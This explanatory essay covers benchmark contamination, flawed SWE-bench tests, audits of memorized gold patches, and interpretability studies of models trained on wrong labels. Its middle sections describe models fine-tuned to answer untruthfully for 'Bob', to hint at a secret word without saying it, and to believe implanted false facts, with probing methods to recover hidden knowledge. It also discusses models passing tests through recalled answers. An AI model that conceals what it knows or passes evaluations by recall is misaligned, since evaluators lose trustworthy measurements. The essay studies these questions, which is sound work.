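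A mistaken ceiling can make an innocent score look impossible. In an earlier paper, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the lowest error rate that any image classifier could achieve. They used CIFAR-10 images that about 50 people had each labelled, and grouped the ten classes into two, such as animals and artifacts. If 80% of people call an image an animal and 20% call it an artifact, even the best classifier will disagree with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time. Averaging the smaller share over all the images gives the minimum error. (The coin flip in the 2025 scheme sets both shares to exactly one half, so nobody has to estimate them.)

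A network called Vision Transformer had a lower error than this supposed minimum in all four groupings that Ishida and his co-authors tried. It also beat the minimum on a fresh set of images, which made overfitting to the test set an unlikely explanation. The researchers concluded that the estimated minimum was too high. CIFAR-10's original labels came from image searches, and workers only had to remove the mismatches. The 50 people had to choose among ten classes from a tiny, blurred picture, so they disagreed more than the original labels warranted. When the network's answers were scored against labels drawn from those same people, its error was no longer below the minimum.

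### What a flagged model could do without the key

When a model matches many more planted answers than chance would explain, the best explanation is that the published answers influenced it somehow, possibly through a source other than the benchmark's own files. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer removed every passage of the books from a model's training data. The model would still be more likely to produce "Harry Potter" than the other names on the list, because so many other pages mention him. Similarly, a model that never saw the original test could learn a benchmark's planted answers from a web page that quotes them.

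Land and Bikel noted that choosing the best-scoring version of a model can also leak information about the answer keys into it. If developers try 100 versions that can all solve every question and that choose their answers independently of one another, there is a 16% chance that at least one will score 65 or more on the two-answer test. The 0.002 probability holds only if the developers choose a model without looking at its score.

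Angulo and colleagues describe detection as a floor, because the test can reveal that a model has seen the answers but can never rule it out. *How Much Is Left Matters* reports, for example, that some models fine-tuned from heavily flagged ones showed almost no recall, although they may have inherited what the earlier models gained from the leak.

Detection also leaves open how much of a flagged model's score depends on the leak. After training on the eight-trigger version of MMLU-Pro, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 both activated all eight triggers. Llama-2's score on the ordinary questions had risen from 16.1% to 61.6%, so it owed most of its new score to the exposure. Qwen's had risen from 61.1% to 77.6%, so it could already answer most of the questions before it saw the doctored test. (It may have met some of the original questions earlier, which Cheng and colleagues could not rule out.)

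The same uncertainty applies to single questions. A trained model that answers A to a question ending in a trigger phrase may still be able to produce the right answer, J, and might do so if the phrase were removed. On the altered train question, a model that gives 207 from memory may or may not be able to calculate that the journey takes 205 minutes. Changing the departure time, as in the test for truth-tracking, would help show whether it can.

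## SWE-bench Verified and tests that reject correct solutions

Programming benchmarks can unintentionally contain something close to a planted answer. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests for some tasks accept only code that uses a particular name, even though that name is not in the task description. A model that uses the name may have seen the original solution.

### Tests as an answer key

Each task comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone opened an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change, and a programmer responded with a pull request, which is a submission of new code, along with tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests or the programmer's fix, which is called the gold patch.

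A grading program then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second already passed and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model gets the point only if every test passes. The tests are therefore the answer key, and code that looks nothing like the gold patch can pass if it behaves as they require.

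Some tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to each, and in August 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. They come from 12 Python projects. Nearly half are from Django, a framework for building websites, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

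The review missed some defective tests. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show the types declared in that code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. If a model writes a correct function but calls it `read_type_hint`, the tests stop with an error before they check what the code does.

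### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark. These were the tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to have serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

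- 49 tasks (35.5%) had narrow tests, which require details of the code that the description doesn't specify.
- 26 (18.8%) had wide tests, which check for functions that the description doesn't ask for.
- 7 (5.1%) had other flaws.

`get_annotation` is an example of a narrow test. A wide test comes from SymPy, an algebra library, where a programmer fixed three bugs in one pull request. The task describes only one bug, but its tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

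The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reports that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. That figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If o3 had memorized a name that a test required and passed the task every time, the engineers would not have reviewed that task. The word sense audit could miss errors in the same way.

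OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, a solution passes the tests only if it includes a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1.

The 31 tasks are probably all among the 82 flawed ones, in which case GPT-5.2 solved 38% of the flawed tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the model made, and more attempts would give it more chances to guess a name.

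### Reproducing the original fixes

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions or supply the opening words of the reply.

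A judge model rated each response for how much new information about the task it contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples the company published. OpenAI reports that all three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for certain tasks, but it does not say how many tasks.

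Gemini's example is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave it only the task's identifier, django__django-11099, which doesn't reveal what the task is about, and asked for the description and the gold patch. Gemini correctly replied that Django was accepting usernames that ended with a line break. Django had been checking usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. Gemini also correctly gave the file, both affected classes, the old and new patterns, and the line numbers.

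A good programmer could work out this change from the issue, but not from the identifier, so Gemini had almost certainly been trained on material about the task. It may have memorized the issue rather than the fix, since the issue text it reproduced included the new pattern. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 patches for the original SWE-bench, in which about a third of the issue descriptions included the complete solution.

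The other two published examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude recited a comment and some code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The pull request deleted those lines, but OpenAI presents the code as the change it introduced. Claude could have learned the lines from a copy of the library from before the fix, without seeing the fix itself.

GPT-5.2 received a hint containing most of the issue's title and produced the two lines that a Django fix had added. These lines stop a login attempt early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for a login name supplied under another label, such as email. Django would therefore reject logins that use another label.

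### Other ways to pass

A model that passes a test requiring an unstated detail may have been exposed to the original fix. As with wrong answer keys, the strength of this evidence depends on how often a model would pass without that exposure.

Sometimes a model that had never seen the fix could guess the detail. The file that gained `get_annotation` already had a function called `get_visibility`, so a programmer following the project's habits might well choose the required name. The programmer would also have to guess where the function goes, what inputs it takes and what it returns. For wide tests, a careful programmer might fix more than the issue asks. Someone repairing the SymPy function, for example, might notice that it couldn't handle composite moduli (divisors that are not prime).

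Suppose a model that had not seen the 82 flawed tasks in training could pass each one 10% of the time. It would pass about eight, so 31 passes would be very hard to explain without recall. If the rate were 40%, it would pass about 33, and 31 passes would not be evidence of recall. Researchers could estimate the actual rate by giving a model the issues behind pull requests written after its training ended and counting how often its code satisfied the unstated requirements of the project's own tests.

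A model may also have learned about later versions of the library in training. The Django 4.1 documentation describes `edit_only`, so a model could learn about it without seeing SWE-bench. Brand and Denain note that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models have had plenty of time to learn such details. OpenAI reasonably counts this knowledge as contamination, since it helps a model pass without working out the solution itself, but removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not prevent it.

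*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a scale that helps separate these kinds of knowledge. The model receives the task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, starting with the broadest, before it can see the project's code. The researchers record whether it can name the affected files or functions, explain the logic of the repair, or reproduce lines from the patch or tests. Reproducing lines that the fix added is much better evidence that the model has seen the fix than naming a file, which may only require familiarity with the project.

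Finally, the auditors may have judged a task too strictly. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and found 14 invalid. Although they were deliberately strict, they estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, well below the minimum of 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit. They counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned a failure with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, though many programmers would have handled both. They add that relying more on projects' own conventions could bring the estimate closer to 5%.

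This makes the 31 passes ambiguous. GPT-5.2 may have recalled the fixes, or some of the tasks may not have been almost impossible.

Later scores raise the same problem. If no model could legitimately pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 93.9%, so that model must have passed at least about 51 of them. Under Brand and Denain's estimate, the highest legitimate score would be between 90% and 95%, and the reported score would be much less surprising.

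Anthropic screened its results for memorization. A Claude model estimated how likely each solution was to have come from memory. It looked for exact copies of code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the problems flagged for any of the models it was comparing. At its reference threshold, this reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. But such a screen could easily miss a model that recalled one function name and wrote the rest itself, because a single shared name looks like an ordinary similarity.

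### A required name is not a false answer

Suppose a task asks for a program that calculates how many minutes a train journey from 9:40 to 13:05 takes. The correct answer is 205, so if the hidden test expects 265, a model has to return a wrong answer to pass. If the test expects 205 but calls a function named `journey_minutes`, the model has to use that name, and its function can still calculate the time correctly.

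`get_annotation` and `edit_only` are requirements of this second kind. Other names would have worked equally well, so using the required one can be a sign of recall, but it isn't a mistake. GPT-5.2 could have remembered the name `edit_only` and worked out the parameter's implementation on its own, so a pass may combine recall of an arbitrary detail with a correct and original solution. The names resemble deliberately planted answers, but programmers didn't choose them at random, so we don't know how often a model would guess them without having seen them.

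Benchmark makers could repair many narrow tests by adding the names they require to the task descriptions. Comparing each model's scores before and after the change would show how much it had lost by not knowing those names. A model that could write the code but not supply the names would gain more than one that already knew or could guess them.

A pass doesn't guarantee correct code either. The grading program runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these may not cover everything a patch affects. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of the projects review AI-written patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they would have rejected about half of the patches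 that had passed. Some objections were about style, but others were about code that didn't fix the problem. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the original human fixes, so not every rejection was due to a fault specific to AI-written code. After adjusting for this, the approval rate for AI-written patches was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

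When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The agents could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them distinguish names that a model could infer from names it could not. The engineers formed their own opinion of each task before they saw the filter's analysis. These are better safeguards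 against excessive strictness than reading the description alone. But the 30% also includes tests that check too little, so it is not a count of tests that reject correct solutions.

The July audit doesn't report any test for recall. But OpenAI had run its earlier contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro, and its February post reports much rarer and weaker signs of recall there. No model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorization to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score in April. Anthropic also acknowledged, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, that its screens had flagged some problems in both benchmarks. So there is some evidence of recall on SWE-bench Pro, but it is separate from the finding that 30% of the tasks are broken.

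### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI ran both audits, and it competes with other companies on these benchmarks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may have a strategic interest in dismissing a contaminated benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also created SWE-bench Verified and reported contamination in its own model.

Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed". It doesn't explain the label and still cites the earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's figures. In its own test runs, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's history from after the original issue. This rules out one alternative to recall, that the model looked up the fix during the test.

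There is some independent evidence of memorization. *What's in a Benchmark?* summarizes a study by Liang and colleagues, which found that models did worse on issues from outside the benchmark. Memorization would produce such a drop, but it could also occur because the outside issues were harder.

To check OpenAI's audits directly, researchers would need a list of the tasks it judged defective and its reason for each. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI has not published this list for either benchmark. If it did, other engineers could judge the same tasks without seeing OpenAI's verdicts, and researchers could count how often each model passes tests that require unstated details.

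## What models compute when trained on wrong answers

When GPT-5.2 passed a flawed SWE-bench task, it may have recalled a required name and worked out the rest of the code. A model may also combine recall with calculation when it gives a single wrong answer. If it answers 265 to the train question because it trained on the false key, it may still have calculated 205 along the way. The answer alone doesn't show whether it did, so researchers have trained models on labels they knew to be wrong and examined the models' internal states.

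A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes an updated list to the next. Only the last layer's activations lead directly to the next word, so earlier layers may contain information that never appears in the answer.

### Sums with false answers

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small four-layer model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They trained it from scratch, so it had no earlier knowledge of arithmetic. In 5% of the sums, they replaced the correct answer with a random number that differed from it in every digit. For 3536 + 4028, for example, they trained the model to answer 6108 instead of 7564. Correct addition gives a different digit in every position, so the model had to memorize 6108 to reproduce it. A shared mistake can't explain a match between the model's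 answer and the false one either, because the false answers were random, like planted answers in a benchmark.

Most of the analysis concerns the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 of 12,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. At that stage, it would start its answer to 3536 + 4028 with 7. After about step 5,000, it began to switch to the recorded answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them, and started its answer to that sum with 6. It still correctly answered nearly all of a separate set of 10,000 uncorrupted sums.

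On the corrupted sums, then, the fully trained model was string-tracking. On new sums it calculated.

Du and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might recognize a memorized sum and skip the addition, or it might always add and then overwrite the result. They tested these with the logit lens, which feeds the activations from an intermediate layer directly into the model's output step. This shows which digit the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

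At the third layer, the lens showed the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. At the fourth and last layer, it showed the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%. For a sum like 3536 + 4028, the lens often showed the correct 7 at the third layer and the memorized 6 at the fourth.

The 50% may reflect a partly finished sum. Adding only the thousands digits gives the correct first digit about half the time, because about half of these sums have no carry from the hundreds. In 3536 + 4028, for example, nothing carries from the hundreds, so 3 + 4 is enough to give 7. But even a partly finished sum would be evidence against the idea that the model skips the addition.

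Du and colleagues found stronger evidence with a simpler test. When they supplied the correct first digit after the equals sign, the model completed the correct sum almost every time. Given "3536 + 4028 = 7", it should therefore continue with 564, although the only answer it had trained on for this sum was 6108. Memorizing the false answer had not destroyed the model's ability to add the two numbers.

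Du and colleagues also compared the trained model with a copy saved at step 1,000 to find the change that produced the false answer. In the early copy, one neuron (a single unit within a layer) was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After training, its overall pattern was similar but noisier, and its activation on 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. This drop helped change the answer from the correct 7564 to the false 6108. When they put the early copy's activations into the trained model's later layers, the model's preference for memorized answers dropped sharply, but it still answered new sums correctly.

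The small model's size doesn't seem to explain the main result. Du and colleagues again trained a model from scratch, this time with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, and repeated the logit-lens test. The correct digit appeared in the earlier layers, and the memorized one replaced it in later layers.

### Removing a step from the calculation

The second task in *Reason to Rote* has a clearer intermediate step. The model learns facts about invented people, such as that Drew mentors Adam and has a crush on Helen. It then answers questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, Helen, it first has to identify Drew as Adam's mentor. Du and colleagues again corrupted 5% of the training answers, this time by replacing the correct person with a random one.

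A model that has memorized a false answer could go straight from the question to the recorded name without identifying Drew. To test whether the model still identified the right people, Du and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. Partway through the model's eight layers, a probe could predict the correct final person for more than 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance.

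They then disrupted the intermediate step by removing the part of the activations from which a probe could identify Drew. Once the probe succeeded less than 10% of the time, they let the model continue. For comparison, they also removed a random part.

Without the information about Drew, the model assigned a substantially lower probability to the memorized false answer. The effect was largest at an early layer. The probability of correct answers to new questions fell even more, as one would expect, because the model can't work them out without knowing who the mentor is. So the model partly relied on a correct intermediate step to recall a wrong answer.

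Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads its memory of each false answer over several cues, including the words of the question and the results of its own calculation, rather than storing the answers in a simple lookup table. Their experiments disabling parts of the addition model support this. Disabling the components that read the thousands digits badly damaged correct addition and did less damage to recall of the false answers. Disabling the components that read the hundreds digits did similar damage to recall but only mildly affected addition.

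This could explain why small changes to a question often disrupt memorized answers. If the model has been calculating all along, it can give the calculated answer when recall fails. In the train question, a model that had memorized 265 might answer 195 if the departure time were changed from 9:40 to 9:50.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

An earlier experiment used larger models that already had some knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of two-answer questions. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Asked about 3536 + 4028 = 8564, the model should answer "False"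 for Alice and "True" for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answers from activations on Alice's questions, then applied them to Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

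In a harder version, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that had learned Bob's labels and 0.87 for probes trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. The best type worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the answer that the model was about to give, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that the memorized answer appears late.

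Some of this is unsurprising, because a model has to work out the true sum to tell whether a sum's first digit is exactly one too high. But other rules don't depend on the truth. For film and product reviews, Bob's rule depends only on whether the review contains words from a list of positive ones, not on the reviewer's opinion. The best type of probe still recovered 92% of the gap for these reviews in the harder test.

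The models had also trained on Alice's correct answers, which is a more serious difference from a leaked key. They had to keep giving correct answers in one context while learning to give wrong ones in another. A model that absorbs a wrong benchmark key may have had no such training to preserve the right answer. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes with random weights sometimes did reasonably well, so one successful probe is not strong evidence.

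Later researchers tried other ways to recover information that a model doesn't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word from the model's activations, but methods that used only its responses also worked. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes newer tools that use a separate decoder trained to interpret activations, and instead proposes training a second personality within the model to report on them.

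### Students that copy a supervisor's mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had a small "supervisor" model label examples, then trained a larger "student" model on those labels, mistakes included. They tested the students on new questions. A student that copied its supervisor's errors on these questions had learned the supervisor's pattern of mistakes rather than memorized particular wrong answers, much as image networks learn annotators' habits.

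Students trained this way often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, so in those cases they must have copied some errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its student gives the same answer on 80. At least 10 of those shared answers must be wrong, so the student has reproduced at least a third of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

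Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, because larger students had more capacity to imitate. The trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor had answered wrongly. Students copied even less when the training objective included a term that reinforced their own confident predictions. In a few cases, they then matched the correct answers more often than they matched their supervisors.

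Less copying may not explain the whole decline. Most of the language tasks had only two possible answers, so a student that made its own mistake on a question its supervisor got wrong automatically agreed with the supervisor. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes, which would lower this accidental agreement. As with wrong keys, measuring copying requires a baseline, which here is how often a student of the same size would give the supervisor's wrong answers without training on its labels.

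A later study, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), also found that larger students generally agreed less with their supervisors. The exception was plain training on the supervisor's labels, where overall agreement stayed between 0.90 and 0.87 across student sizes. Those figures include questions the supervisors answered correctly, so the drop in copied errors may be larger.

Burns and colleagues found that the type of error mattered as well. In one synthetic experiment, they made labels wrong at random, and students became much more accurate than the labels. When students could reproduce the supervisor's method exactly, they learned its mistakes and barely improved on it. In an extreme version, each prompt stated the supervisor's answer. Students then recovered, on average, only 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels, compared with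 about 20% on the original tasks.

Clerical errors in an answer key resemble the random labels, and repeated misconceptions resemble the mistakes that students could reproduce.

Goel and colleagues later studied how a student model can become more accurate than the teacher that labels its training data. For example, a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. They suggest that the two models have complementary knowledge, so the student can combine what it learns from the labels with what it already knows.

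Burns and colleagues found some evidence that students, the models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, have more correct information than their answers show. A linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate when applied to the original model's final activations. After the model had trained on the supervisor's labels, the probe's accuracy was 78%, well above that of the model's own answers. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. Most of the supervisor's labels were presumably right, however, so this doesn't show that wrong labels help on their own.

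### Training that changes the representation too

The truth isn't always easy to find in a model trained on falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as true. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Such documents consistently describe a world where the claim is true, including evidence for it and its consequences, whereas a corrupted sum contains only a wrong number.

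Researchers trained probes to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. One model used this false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text.

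Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test and got a more mixed result. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate false claims from true ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. They warn that the probes may have detected traces of the training documents' style, and that separating two claims with a probe doesn't mean the model rejects one of them.

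*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on documents about a single false claim biased its activations towards that subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the model's answers agreed with the false claim. A wrong answer key seen among trillions of words of ordinary text may leave a much fainter trace, so probes that work on narrowly fine-tuned models may not find it.

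Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs that a model represents a falsehood as false. They used a refinement of the logit lens to count words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" decoded from the model's middle layers while it processed an answer. In the original model, the count was high for answers based on a false claim. After the model was trained on documents that asserted the claim, the count was low for that claim but still high for falsehoods it had not been trained on. This suggests that the training changed more than the final answer, although a low count doesn't show that the model has lost the true fact.

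A wrong benchmark key is probably more like Du and colleagues' corrupted sums than like these documents. It is usually a bare letter, number or phrase, and correct information on the same subject may appear in many other places in the training data. For an obscure fact with few other sources, the key could have more influence on what the model represents.

### Correct answers recalled from a leaked benchmark

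None of these experiments examines a wrong answer from a benchmark's key that a model learned during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studies correct answers. It focuses mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words in Wu and colleagues' tests. Earlier researchers had found that further training improved the model's MATH-500 score even when they rewarded it at random or for wrong answers.

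Yan and colleagues suspect that this training made the model better at retrieving answers it had already memorized. They focused on questions the model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. By copying activations from the later version of the model into the earlier one, they traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20. They could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. They didn't find the same pattern in a Llama model that had shown no sign of memorizing the benchmark.

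If this explanation is right, the original model had stored correct answers to questions it got wrong. But Yan and colleagues assumed that every question whose answer changed from wrong to right had leaked. Some answers may have changed because the model had learned to organize or format its solutions better. That is how they explain its small gains on LiveMathBench, which they consider free of leaks.

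### What governs an answer and what a model represents

A factor governs an answer if changing that factor would have changed the answer. The recorded label governed the answer 6108, since the model gave 7564, the correct sum of 3536 and 4028, before it memorized the label. A model represents the information in its activations, whether or not that information affects the answer. A wrong answer can therefore be good evidence of what governed it, but it is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the correct one. The model that answered 6108 could still add the two numbers, and had apparently begun to do so.

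The experiments don't show that this is always true. Du and colleagues' main models were tiny, and the addition model saw each false answer about 600 times, far more often than most benchmark answers are likely to appear in a large model's training data. It also had to answer without writing out any steps. A model that reasons in writing might calculate 205 and then answer 265, and a reader could see the conflict without a probe.

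Probes can also find information that the model doesn't use. Removing Drew from the activations showed that the model used that intermediate step, but a probe that reads out a correct answer can't show whether the model uses it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raises the related question of whether a successful measurement reveals what a model knows or supplies something the model lacked. A probe trained on correct labels can learn part of the task from them.

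If a model answers 265 because it memorized the key, it may still have represented 205 or been able to calculate it, but its answer doesn't establish either.

Researchers could look for the right answer in cases like this by applying the logit lens to an open model on MMLU questions where it reproduces a wrong answer from the key. Each question has one correct option, the wrongly keyed option and two others. If the middle layers pointed to the correct option more often than to either of the two others, the model would probably have registered the right answer before giving the wrong one. They would also have to shuffle the options to rule out a preference for certain letters.

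## Whether wrong-key matches make correct answers lucky

A model that answers 265 to the train question because it memorized the false key has got one question wrong. Someone might argue that if the model recites keys, it got the other questions right only because the people who wrote their keys were right. Its correct answers would then be lucky, and would not show that it knows anything.

### The argument in steps

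No one appears to have published this argument about language models, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. On questions with wrong keys, the model gives the false answer because it recites the key.
2. It answers questions with correct keys by the same method.
3. If one of those correct keys had been wrong, the method would have produced a false answer.
4. When such a method produces a correct answer, the answer is correct by luck.
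5. The model's correct answers are therefore lucky, and a lucky answer is not knowledge.

Premise 1 requires a match rate above the baseline, because some wrong-key matches occur when the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Even if premise 1 is true, the other premises still need a defence.

The idea that luck rules out knowledge is old, but modern discussion of it starts with a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes one of his cases. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

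Reciting a correct key has little in common with Gettier's case. Smith reasons from a false belief, and his conclusion is true only by coincidence. When someone correctly calculates 205 and records it, and a model then memorizes it, no step goes wrong. A closer match would be a key-writer who miscalculated the answer as 265 and then mistyped it as 205, the right answer.

A better parallel is a later case that Carl Ginet devised and Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry drives through a county full of facades that look like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. He makes no false inference, but he still seems not to know it is a barn, because he was right by luck. If the wrong keys are the facades, a model that recites a correct key is like Henry looking at the real barn.

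The closest published arguments rely on other evidence of luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses machines that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly, and compares them to Gettier cases. It uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and succeeding by luck. Its evidence of luck is an incorrect explanation of the same action, whereas the argument from wrong keys relies on false answers to other questions.

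Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, apply five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One, based on Linda Zagzebski's work, requires a true belief that the model holds only because it aims at the truth. Zagzebski illustrates how luck can defeat this with a conscientious judge who convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person by accident. Fierro and colleagues don't apply the definition to wrong answer keys. (They also credit Robert Nozick with defining knowledge as justified true belief, although his own account has no justification condition.)

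In their survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, majorities of both groups agreed with the definition based on Zagzebski's work. But 52% of the computer scientists also agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. Someone who thinks true belief is enough can ignore most of the worry about luck. People sometimes use "know" in this sense in everyday speech. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, we ask how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and we only want to count those who would answer "Vienna". A benchmark score is a count of that kind, but the luck argument is about a more demanding sense of "know".

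### Nozick's sensitivity condition

In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1988) proposes that knowledge requires more than true belief. He adds two conditions about what the person would have believed in other circumstances. If the claim were false, she would not believe it, and if it were true, she would. He describes a belief that meets both conditions as tracking the truth.

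The first of these became known as sensitivity. It explains why Smith doesn't know, since he would have believed his either-or claim even if Brown had been in Boston. It also implies that Henry doesn't know, if a facade would have stood in the real barn's place.

In the book, Nozick ties the condition to a method because of cases like this one, which Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, quotes. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would believe it anyway. She surely knows that he is well, because she can see him. The condition therefore becomes:

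*S* knows that *p* by method *M* only if, were *p* false, *S* would not believe *p* by *M*.

The family's reassurance no longer counts against her, because it is a different method from looking.

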